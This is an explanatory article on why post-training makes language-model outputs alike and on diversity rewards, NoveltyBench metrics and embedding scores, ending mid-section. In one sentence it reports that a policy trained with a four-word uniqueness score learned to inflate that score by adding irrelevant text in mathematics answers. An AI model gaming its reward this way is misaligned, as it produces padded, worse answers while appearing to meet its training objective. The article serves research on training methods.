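# Diversity rewards and diverse preference optimization for open-ended text generation

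## Why do a trained model's answers become alike?

Diversity rewards and diverse preference optimization are ways of training a language model to give answers to the same open-ended request that are both good and different from each other. An open-ended request, such as one for a short story, a metaphor or a café name, has many acceptable answers. Researchers developed these methods because ordinary training tends to make a model's answers alike. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a story ten times often gets much the same story each time.

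A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program generates a response by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses to a given prompt. This distribution is called the policy, π(y), where y is a response.

Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then collect preferences by showing raters two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. A reward model is trained on these choices to score the quality of each response y, written r(y). The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry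 model, is that a rater picks response a over response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where the logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward instead of a reward model.

### What reward maximization permits

Suppose the only aim of training were to maximize the average reward, and that three jokes about coffee score 1 while every other response scores less. A policy that generates each joke a third of the time earns an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that always generates the first joke. Both are optimal, so maximizing the average reward doesn't require keeping the second and third jokes.

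In practice the learning process tends to favour whichever good answer was already common. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, shows how. It samples a group of K responses to one prompt, scores them and gives each an advantage, its reward minus the group's mean:

A(i) = r(i) − (r(1) + … + r(K)) / K

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Take a group of four in which joke A appears twice, joke B once, and a failed joke once, with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.75 gives each good joke an advantage of 0.25 and the failure −0.75. The original version of the method also divides by the group's standard deviation. Joke A is reinforced twice and B only once, so A's lead over B grows although A is no better. If all four jokes are good, every advantage is zero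 and training does not correct the imbalance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the aim of maximizing expected reward, and treats the usual safeguard, the KL penalty, as only opposing that pressure.

### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty is a cost for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy now maximizes

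average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact form:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, and what remains is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also sets out. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π⋆ is the one optimum.

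Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π⋆(a)/π⋆(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2025) use this ratio to ask whether a perfectly trained policy would be diverse at all.

In the first, jokes A and B are equally good, and the reference model tells A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. The exponential is exp(0) = 1, so the ratio stays at 15 to 1 whatever the value of β. If all the other responses are much worse and training nearly removes them, A's probability rises to about 94% and B's to about 6%, because the penalty preserves the reference model's skew toward A.

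In the second case, the reference model gives A and B the same probability, but A's reward is higher by 1. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. A consistent difference in the reward model's scores is enough to produce this ratio, even if most readers wouldn't find A noticeably better. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the reward gap is only 0.1, but the ratio exceeds 10⁴³ because β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used.

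A reward gap can also favour a rare answer. Joke B starts out 15 times less likely than A, so at β = 0.1 it needs a reward about 0.27 higher to become equally likely. If its reward is 0.5 higher, B becomes ten times as likely as A. The two are about equally likely only within a narrow range of reward gaps, which ordinary training does not target.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove, correctly, that every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but an answer with one chance in 22,000 will almost never appear in ten or even a hundred samples, which is collapse for someone who wants several ideas. A large enough β does keep the policy near the reference model, but the policy then learns less from the reward.

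Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It takes the expression for the reward given above and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model. Since the rater's choice depends only on a difference of rewards, Z cancels. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

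−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

The preference loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Neither this loss nor GRPO's advantage depends on whether two good responses resemble each other. Methods that encourage variety add that information through the choice of preference pairs, as in diverse preference optimization (DivPO), or through a reward that depends on the other responses in the group.

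### Familiar text earns more

Exactly equal rewards may be rare in practice, because raters seem to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the learned reward as true quality plus α times the log-probability of the response under a base model. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher reward. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with both responses in each pair rated equally for correctness. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

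Adding this bias to the formula for π⋆ raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β were both 0.1, the power would be 2, and the 15-to-1 ratio between the two jokes would become 225 to 1. The measured values of α should not be used directly in this formula, because the fit used log-probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole response. Some of the measured effect could also be fair judgement, since equally correct answers can differ in quality and the typical one may be clearer. Still, a bias in this direction could explain why training sharpens a skew that the penalty alone would leave unchanged.

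### How much narrowing there is, and when it happens

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced output diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can now trace this change through a whole training pipeline, because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, used four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter version: the base model and the models after SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They cut human stories at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length and had each checkpoint write five continuations from every cut. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a public website. They then measured how far apart the continuations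 were using a style encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector describing its manner of writing.

On the *New Yorker* stories, the spread among the five continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT, and to between 37% and 43% after DPO and reinforcement learning. Nearly all of this drop had occurred by the end of DPO. Variation within each story also fell. The share of sentences expressing conflict dropped from about 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the final model, compared with about 20% in the human text. The share of neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human text.

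The base model is a poor target, however. Its style varied about six times as much from story to story as human writers' did, and the final model's varied about half as much as theirs, so training first removed excess variation and then removed too much. The first step of the comparison may also partly reflect a change of prompt, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints received a chat instruction to continue it. This does not affect the drop between SFT and DPO. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the stories felt more alike.

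*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), a second study, places the loss elsewhere. It tested Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. It compared two lines of models trained in the same three stages on different data: Think, which learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table shows the spread that remained on story writing, with the base model set to 1.

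| Study and model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 32B, style | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, 7B Instruct, meaning | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, 7B Think, meaning | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

All three end with about the same variety, but the smaller models lose most of theirs during SFT. The studies measured different things at different sampling temperatures, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their two lines to training data. The Think models imitated only two teacher models and lost 62% of their diversity at SFT, averaged over the 15 tasks, against 38% for Instruct. The Instruct line then lost another 23 points at DPO, where Think lost 4, so it is hard to attribute the loss to a single algorithm. *Fine-Tuning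 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that some models are more varied on some datasets than the target they should match.

The final 7B models wrote less varied stories than the base model, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. When the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO, the resulting model kept nearly all of its variety on stories but won only about half of the comparisons. The rewards in that training were unrelated to fiction, so they did little to improve the stories or make them more alike.

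Sometimes a repeated answer comes from specific examples in the training data. Many models write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. It compared responses by the cosine similarity of their embedding vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For responses from the same model to the same request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

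These numbers make the effect look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Even pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but nobody had collected human answers to the same requests to show how large it is. Some concentration is clear without an encoder. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared for reanalysis, 90.2% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. None of this shows that post-training is the cause, because the study did not follow models from one training stage to the next. The Olmo comparisons are better evidence on that question.

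### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Sampling more randomly can still leave one answer almost certain. Temperature divides the model's log-scores for the next token before they become probabilities, so a temperature of 2 replaces the odds between two tokens with their square root. Odds of 22,000 to 1 shrink only to about 150 to 1. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports similarly large gaps in real models. On prompts that called for an even choice among options, more than 94% of calls gave the same option, and some gaps in log-score exceeded 14, which means odds of over a million to 1. At temperature 2, a gap of 14 would still give odds of about 1,100 to 1.

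Higher temperatures also do harm because they act on every token, making senseless words more likely as well as unusual plots. Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid this by sampling at temperature 2 with min-p, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one. Even so, 61.2% of response pairs stayed above 0.8 similarity. The Olmo stories had already lost most of their spread at a temperature of 1.2.

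Prompting does better. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several responses at once, each with a stated probability, and report that in creative writing this produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity, and they dispute the inference that if min-p fails, the solution must be training. The more modest case for training, which Jiang and colleagues make in their revised text, is that changing the model would preserve variety by default, for users who never think to ask for it.

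## What counts as a different response?

Any method that rewards variety needs a rule for when two responses are different. The rule can go by their words, their meaning, their style, or what one response would add for someone who has already read the other. These often disagree, even on something as short as a joke. Suppose someone asks for a short joke about programming and gets "Why do programmers prefer dark mode? Because light attracts bugs." Compare it with three other answers:

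- A paraphrase: "Coders like a black screen, since bugs fly towards a bright one."
- The same punchline in a new scene: "A programmer unscrewed every bulb in the office. 'Light attracts bugs,' she explained."
- Almost the same words with a different point: "Why do programmers prefer dark mode? Because light attracts managers."

In the table, word overlap is the number of different words that appear in both jokes, divided by the number that appear in either.

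| Compared with the dark-mode joke | Word overlap | Meaning | Style | Use to someone who has read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5% | Same | Different | Very little |
| Office joke | 15% | Same pun, new scene | Different | Probably little |
| Manager joke | 82% | Different | Same | A new joke |

Word overlap ranks the jokes backwards, because the manager joke is the only one with a new point but shares by far the most words with the original. The problem gets worse in longer texts. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that overlap in runs of n words (n-grams) drops to zero as a passage grows, so a long paraphrase looks completely new.

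Embeddings handle paraphrase better because an encoder gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. But the vectors also reflect the topic, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out, so an encoder might well place the manager joke close to the original. A style encoder, like the one in *Narrative Flattening*, should group the jokes differently again, because the manager joke keeps the riddle form and the other two drop it.

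Whether two responses should count as different depends on why someone wants several. An editor choosing between wordings would find a paraphrase useful, but a person looking for a joke to tell needs another punchline. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the stricter rule and count two jokes that play on the double meaning of "bug" as one answer. They follow a definition from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety that researchers have used to test several of the training methods.

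### How NoveltyBench detects a difference

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) calls two responses different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and functionally equivalent otherwise. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this definition. The paper also treats differences in style, tone or length as too slight to count.

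The authors wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts. These ask for a random choice (the roll of an imaginary die), one of many correct facts (a capital city in Africa), a piece of creative writing, or an opinion. Eight of the authors also answered each of these 100 prompts for comparison. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses printed in the paper. The eight people all worked or studied at the same university, so the authors treat their variety as a rough lower bound on that of people in general.

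The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues first removed inappropriate prompts and limited how many could come from one IP address, because a few heavy users had skewed the collection towards topics such as anime. GPT-4o then selected English prompts that made one clear request and allowed several valid answers. The researchers checked 50 prompts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and agreed with 85% of its decisions.

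Some of the selected prompts are odd tests of variety. One asks for an introduction to "audit" as a research method in social science, and a student may not want ten different introductions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not address how much variety users want.

An equivalence classifier takes two responses and predicts whether a person would call them equivalent. To build one, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses from a range of models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a pre-trained language model suited to classification, on 1,000 of these pairs and kept 100 for testing. The classifier matched the human labels better than standard similarity scores did, and better than two OpenAI models fine-tuned on the same data.

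The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, but an appendix gives 71%. Both report an F1 score of 0.811, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. On 100 pairs, that score is possible with 21 errors but not with 29, so 79% is probably correct. With so few test pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. One author labelled the pairs, so the test mostly shows how well the classifier matches a single person's judgement.

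*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared the classifier with a larger group of people. Eleven annotators marked each of 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or meaningfully different. The researchers computed how strongly several measures correlated with the majority vote, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Correlation with the majority vote |
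|---|---|
| NoveltyBench's equivalence classifier | 0.60 |
| Difference in vocabulary | 0.63 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 |
| Language models told what should differ for the task | 0.90–0.94 |

The classifier did no better than comparing words. It did especially badly on requests with several correct factual answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country, with a correlation of only 0.13 for requests of this kind. That figure is based on 15 pairs, but these differences should be among the easiest to detect.

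The evidence that language-model judges outperform embeddings is weaker than it looks. The majority vote is either "same" or "different", while an embedding distance can differ for every pair. Even a distance that ranked every different pair above every equivalent one would have a correlation of at most about 0.87 with the vote, so 0.78 is close to the maximum. The test may also have favoured the judges, because two of the three methods for generating pairs prompted GPT-4o to produce the same kind of difference that the judges were used to detect.

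Human annotators agreed least about creative writing, where their labels matched 74% of the time, compared with 90% overall. This limits how well any classifier can do on stories and poems, which are the main use for many methods that train for variety.

### From pairs to Distinct and utility

The classifier handles two responses at a time, so NoveltyBench needs a way to turn its verdicts into classes. A program goes through the responses in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. The response joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. This produces a semantic partition, a division of the responses into clusters of equivalent answers. Distinct is the number of clusters among k responses, usually ten:

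distinct(k) = |{c(1), c(2), …, c(k)}|

where c(i) is the cluster that contains response i.

The classifier's mistakes accumulate in this procedure. Suppose it gets one pair in five wrong, at random. Ten responses that are all different would then have an average Distinct score of about 5.5, because each new response could be wrongly matched with any of several earlier ones. Ten equivalent responses would score about 2. The real errors can't follow this pattern exactly, since one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, averages 6.74. Still, errors of this kind raise low scores and lower high ones, which makes models look more alike than they are.

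Distinct also ignores quality. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest score of the 20 models in the original study, but many of its responses were poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, utility, based on a person who reads responses one after another. After each one, the person asks for another with probability p, called patience, which the benchmark sets to 0.8. A response has value only if it is the first of its class:

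utility(k) = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · [n(1)u(1) + p·n(2)u(2) + … + pᵏ⁻¹·n(k)u(k)]

Here n(i) is 1 if response i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, and u(i) is the response's quality from 1 to 10. The quality is a reward model's score, rescaled to match the distribution of GPT-4's ratings on another benchmark. The fraction at the front makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose all ten responses have a quality of 8. If they are all different, utility is 8. If they are all equivalent, only the first counts, and utility is about 1.8. With three different answers, utility is about 4.4 if they come first, second and third, but about 3.5 if they come first, third and sixth. The first response has 22% of the total weight and the first three have 55%, so a model gains much more from an early alternative than from a late one.

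The two measures can rank models very differently:

| Model | Distinct, out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had the highest utility of the 20 models, although larger models usually gave a better first response. Most of these models came out in 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Three of the larger models roughly matched the variety of the eight human authors when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation and the prompt asked for a different one.

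On the official NoveltyBench leaderboard, each of the 20 models has a Distinct score exactly 1.00 higher than in the paper, with the same utility. GPT-4o mini, for example, has 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the leaderboard. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a public reimplementation, gives it 2.62. Li and colleagues measured 5.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 5.24 in the paper and 6.24 on the leaderboard. The difference may arise because a program numbered the classes from 0 in one case and from 1 in the other. Comparing a leaderboard score with one from the paper can therefore show a false gain of one whole answer.

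Version 1.1 of the protocol replaces both the classifier and the reward model with a language model as the judge, which groups and rates the responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives results under both versions for an untrained 9-billion-parameter model and four models trained from it. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the responses anonymized and shuffled.

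The counts changed only moderately. The untrained model's Distinct score fell from 4.33 to 4.09, the trained models' scores fell by between 0.2 and 0.7, and all five kept the same ranking. Utility changed much more, from 4.01 to 2.27 for the untrained model, partly because the judge gave lower ratings. Its average for the first response was 5.11, compared with 7.58 from the reward model. The two trained models with the highest utility also swapped places. The judge may not be responsible for all of these changes, because the new evaluation also used 100 prompts instead of 400 and allowed responses four times as long. Utility scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

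### Where one answer ends and another begins

Sorting responses into classes assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. But judgements of similarity aren't always transitive. For example, a fourth joke might be "A programmer unscrewed every bulb in the office so that nobody could read her code." It shares a scene with the office joke, and the office joke shares a punchline with the dark-mode joke, but the fourth joke has almost nothing in common with the dark-mode joke.

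If the classifier matches the office joke with both of the others, NoveltyBench's count, Distinct, depends on the order of the jokes. When the office joke comes last, the other two have already formed separate classes, so Distinct is 2. When it comes first or second, it shares a class with one of the others. The program then compares the last joke with a random member of that class, so Distinct is 1 half the time and 2 otherwise. A language model that groups all the responses at once avoids these random comparisons, but it must still assign the office joke to a group.

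The definition of functional equivalence can also give different results depending on which response is read first. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* includes a prompt for a random prime number, which the untrained model once answered with a list of four. Someone who has read the list gains nothing from a reply containing only one of those primes, but someone who has read the single prime might gain from the list. A single label for the pair can't represent both cases.

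An evaluator must also choose how finely to divide the answers. The classifier produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Inspect Evals makes this threshold adjustable, with the original value of 0.102 as the default, and changing it would make the classes broader or narrower. The same choice arises with content. Someone who wants a new metaphor for time would count every comparison to a river as one answer, while a poet who has already settled on a river might count a flooding river, a frozen one and a dry one as different answers.

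*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) handles this with nested categories, such as Wikipedia topics within larger subject areas. It also separates diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). Distinct measures only variety. If one model tells the dark-mode joke 90% of the time and the manager joke 10% of the time, and another tells each joke half the time, Distinct over ten responses will often be 2 for the first model and nearly always 2 for the second. But someone who asks twice will get two different jokes 18% of the time from the first model and 50% of the time from the second.

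Disparity can grow without any increase in variety. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model for variety and measured 64 responses to each prompt. The average embedding distance between responses was 0.26 in the first version and 0.34 in the second, but a classifier found fewer classes of response in the second, 33.4 compared with 37.1. The margins of error for the two counts overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

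For fiction, the most doubtful part of NoveltyBench's definition is its treatment of tone. A model could get a perfect Distinct score by writing ten stories with different plots in the same flat voice. Jain and colleagues include tone among the things that should vary in creative writing, along with genre, point of view, theme and structure. In *Narrative Flattening*, the later models' stories had a flatter tone, which suggests that this matters. The original classifier also accepts only 512 tokens, so it may miss differences late in a long story. Li and colleagues trained a version that accepts longer texts.

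Recommendations raise a different problem, because an answer can include both a choice and a reason. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks which shop to check first for a leather wallet. One of their models suggests Bellroy in two of its four responses, once for its slim designs and warranty and once for its wide range and detailed product information. Li and colleagues describe these two responses as meaningfully distinct. That seems generous, because the user asked for just one suggestion and said they didn't need the whole thought process. After the first response, they already know to check Bellroy. The two responses would have been different if the user had asked why people like Bellroy, because the reasons would then have been the answer.

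Jain and colleagues argue that a single rule can't cover all these cases, and they define what should vary for each of eight kinds of task. A question with one correct answer needs no variety. A mathematics problem should always get the same result, but the method can change. A request for advice calls for different views, and a historical question calls for different perspectives that are all factually accurate. Jain and colleagues' good results with language-model judges support this approach, although the judges were given the correct task type for each prompt. In ordinary use, a program would have to work out the type first, and a mistake could lead it to reward variety where the user wants consistency.

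### Different from the group or from earlier answers

All of these rules compare responses with others from the same model. A response can also differ from the answers that an untrained or earlier model gives. Albalak and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of difference by measuring each response's distance from a reference set and the spread of the responses themselves.

Neither kind of difference guarantees the other. Suppose an untrained model produces the dark-mode joke nine times out of ten and the manager joke once. A trained model that produces each joke half the time has more variety but no new jokes. If training instead led the model to always produce the same new joke about semicolons, every response would differ from the reference set, but there would be no variety. Rewarding responses for differing from the rest of their group can therefore even out how often a model produces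 its existing answers without adding new ones.

The choice of reference set determines what counts as new. Albalak and colleagues use responses from the model before fine-tuning, which tests whether an answer is new for that model. They relate this to the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in human history. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* uses a much broader reference set, a model's pre-training text. A joke that the model never produced in 64 attempts before fine-tuning could still appear thousands of times in that text.

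The result also depends on how the distances are combined. During training, Albalak and colleagues average a response's distance to eight reference answers. If a response exactly copies one of the eight and has a distance of 0.4 from each of the others, its average is 0.35, only slightly lower than if it were 0.4 from all eight. For evaluation, they use the distance to the nearest of 64 reference answers, which is zero if the response exactly copies any of them.

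## How is one response scored against the others?

Training makes individual responses more or less likely, so researchers give each response a diversity score, which measures how much it differs from the others to the same prompt. Distinct and a determinant computed from all the distances in the set each give one number for the whole set, which doesn't show which response added the variety.

They have based this score on the policy's own probabilities, word counts, embeddings, an equivalence classifier, and a language model acting as judge. These can disagree even about four short jokes, three of them from the previous section:

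- Dark mode: "Why do programmers prefer dark mode? Because light attracts bugs."
- Paraphrase: "Coders like a black screen, since bugs fly towards a bright one."
- Managers: "Why do programmers prefer dark mode? Because light attracts managers."
- No idea: "My code works. I have no idea why."

The paraphrase repeats the dark-mode joke, so a score that follows meaning should put both of them below the other two.

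| Joke | Negative log-probability | Inverse word frequency | Share of four-word sequences found in no other joke | Mean embedding distance | Share of groupmates in other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Paraphrase | 9.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.29 | 2/3 |
| Managers | 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1 |
| No idea | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |

The two word-based columns are calculated from the text of the jokes. The probabilities and embedding distances are hypothetical, and the cluster column assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes. The dark-mode joke ranks last or ties for last on all five scores, but the manager joke ranks above the paraphrase only on the cluster score.

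### Rarity under the model

The simplest score, which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues use in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), is the negative log-probability of a response under the policy:

D(i) = −log π(y(i))

A response gets a high score if the policy rarely generates it. In the example, the policy generates the dark-mode joke 20% of the time, the no-idea joke 5%, the manager joke 1% and the paraphrase 0.01%. The paraphrase scores highest by a wide margin because its wording is rare, although its idea is the most common one in the group. The no-idea joke resembles nothing else in the group but ranks third because the policy generates it fairly often.

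This score doesn't compare responses with each other, so it needs no group. It also takes almost no extra compute if the program saves the token probabilities it already computes while sampling. Otherwise, the program has to run each response through the policy once more.

Total negative log-probability favors long responses, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. For example, a 400-token story that averages 0.5 per token scores 200, while a 100-token story that averages 1 scores only 100, even though the short story is less predictable per token. Dividing each score by the number of tokens ranks the short story higher.

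Lanchantin and colleagues divide a response's total log-probability by its length when the model invents a person, but use the total when it lists five words for a story. The number of words is fixed in the second task, but an unusual word often takes several tokens, so the total may favour it both for being improbable and for having more tokens.

### Rare words and unshared phrases

Inverse word frequency does compare responses. A program counts how often each word appears in the group, averages these counts over the words of one response, and inverts the average:

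D(i) = 1 / (average count of the words in response i)

In the dark-mode joke, "why" appears three times in the group and each of the other nine words appears twice. The average is 2.1, which gives a score of 0.48. The manager joke scores slightly higher because "managers" appears only once. The paraphrase and the no-idea joke tie at 0.80. The no-idea joke's score is reduced because it shares the word "why" with the two riddles, even though it uses the word differently.

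Counting words works better when a word is the whole answer than in a story, where much of the average comes from words such as "the" and "was". When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, it gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. For each set of responses, their program picked one of the three attributes and counted how often each value occurred. Paraphrase isn't a problem here, because two people called Astrid have the same name.

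Longer sequences reduce the influence of common words. Li and colleagues tested the following score as an alternative to the classifier in their method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING):

D(i) = different four-word sequences found only in response i / all four-word sequences in response i

The dark-mode joke has ten words, so it has seven four-word sequences. Six of them also appear in the manager joke, so both jokes score 1/7, or about 0.14. The paraphrase and the no-idea joke share no four-word sequence with any other joke, so they score 1.

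A response can reach that maximum with little rewriting. If a model copied a long response but replaced every fourth word, the copy would share no four-word sequence with the original and would score 1, even with three quarters of its words unchanged. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a comparison of ways to sample varied text, found a similar ceiling with sequences of 5 to 12 words. Three sampling methods scored close to 1 in most tests of how far they departed from ordinary samples, so the measure barely distinguished them.

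The four-word score can still be useful as a training signal. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each score, multiplied by a quality reward, and measured Distinct over ten responses. Distinct was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after training for quality alone, 3.59 with the four-word score and 5.49 with the classifier. The comparison is biased towards the classifier, because the researchers trained it on the same human labels as the classifier that computes Distinct. In mathematics, the policy also learned to raise its four-word score by adding irrelevant text.

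Neither word-based score needs model calls, because a program can keep a table of the words or sequences in the group and look up each response's words or sequences there.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings allow a score to reflect meaning without requiring shared words. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, call their version deviation. It is a response's average embedding distance to all the others:

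δ(i) = sum of d(i, j) over every j other than i / (K − 1)

Here d(i, j) is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embedding vectors. Albalak and colleagues use the same average but cap each distance at 1, so two texts whose vectors point in opposing directions count as no farther apart than two whose vectors are perpendicular.

In the example, the dark-mode joke is 0.15 from the paraphrase and 0.12 from the manager joke. The paraphrase and the manager joke are 0.24 apart, and the no-idea joke is 0.48 from each of the others. The no-idea joke therefore has the highest average distance. The paraphrase has a slightly higher average than the manager joke because the encoder places the manager joke close to the dark-mode joke, whose wording it copies. An encoder that represented the punchlines better could rank the manager joke above the paraphrase.

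Chung and colleagues also compute deviation with a style encoder, which is designed to capture whether the same person could have written two texts. The dark-mode and manager jokes should get low deviation scores with this encoder because both are riddles.

The encoder, not the formula, largely determines whether differences in meaning or in style count. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses the same average with similarity in place of distance to measure how much each person's story resembles the others. It notes that there are millions of embedding models and that their dimensions have no interpretable meaning. The study uses several encoders, including the style encoder that Chung and colleagues chose.

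A related score measures the distance from a response's embedding to the average embedding of its group. If every embedding e(i) has length 1 and m is their average, the two scores rank responses identically:

δ(i) = K/(K − 1) · (1 − e(i)·m)

squared distance to m = |m|² − 1 + 2(1 − e(i)·m)

Within a group, both depend only on e(i)·m and increase as it decreases. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the distance to the average, but sets the diversity reward to zero when the responses in a subgroup are too similar. This keeps training from reinforcing tiny differences that may be meaningless, but it also removes the diversity reward from the groups that have collapsed most.

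Rescaling can change a score's influence considerably. Before using deviations as training weights, Chung and colleagues stretch them so that the lowest in each group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then multiply them so that they add up to the number of responses. The four jokes would receive these weights:

| Joke | Deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.29 | 0.53 |
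| Managers | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| No idea | 0.48 | 3.07 |

The no-idea joke has less than twice the deviation of the dark-mode joke, but it gets 77% of the total weight. To combine meaning and style, Chung and colleagues multiply the square roots of the two stretched deviations before the final step. A response with the lowest deviation on either measure therefore gets zero weight. In a group of three, if one response has the lowest deviation in meaning and another has the lowest in style, the third gets all the weight.

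### A yes-or-no verdict

The score in DARLING comes from an equivalence classifier instead of a distance. It is the share of the other responses that belong to different clusters of the semantic partition:

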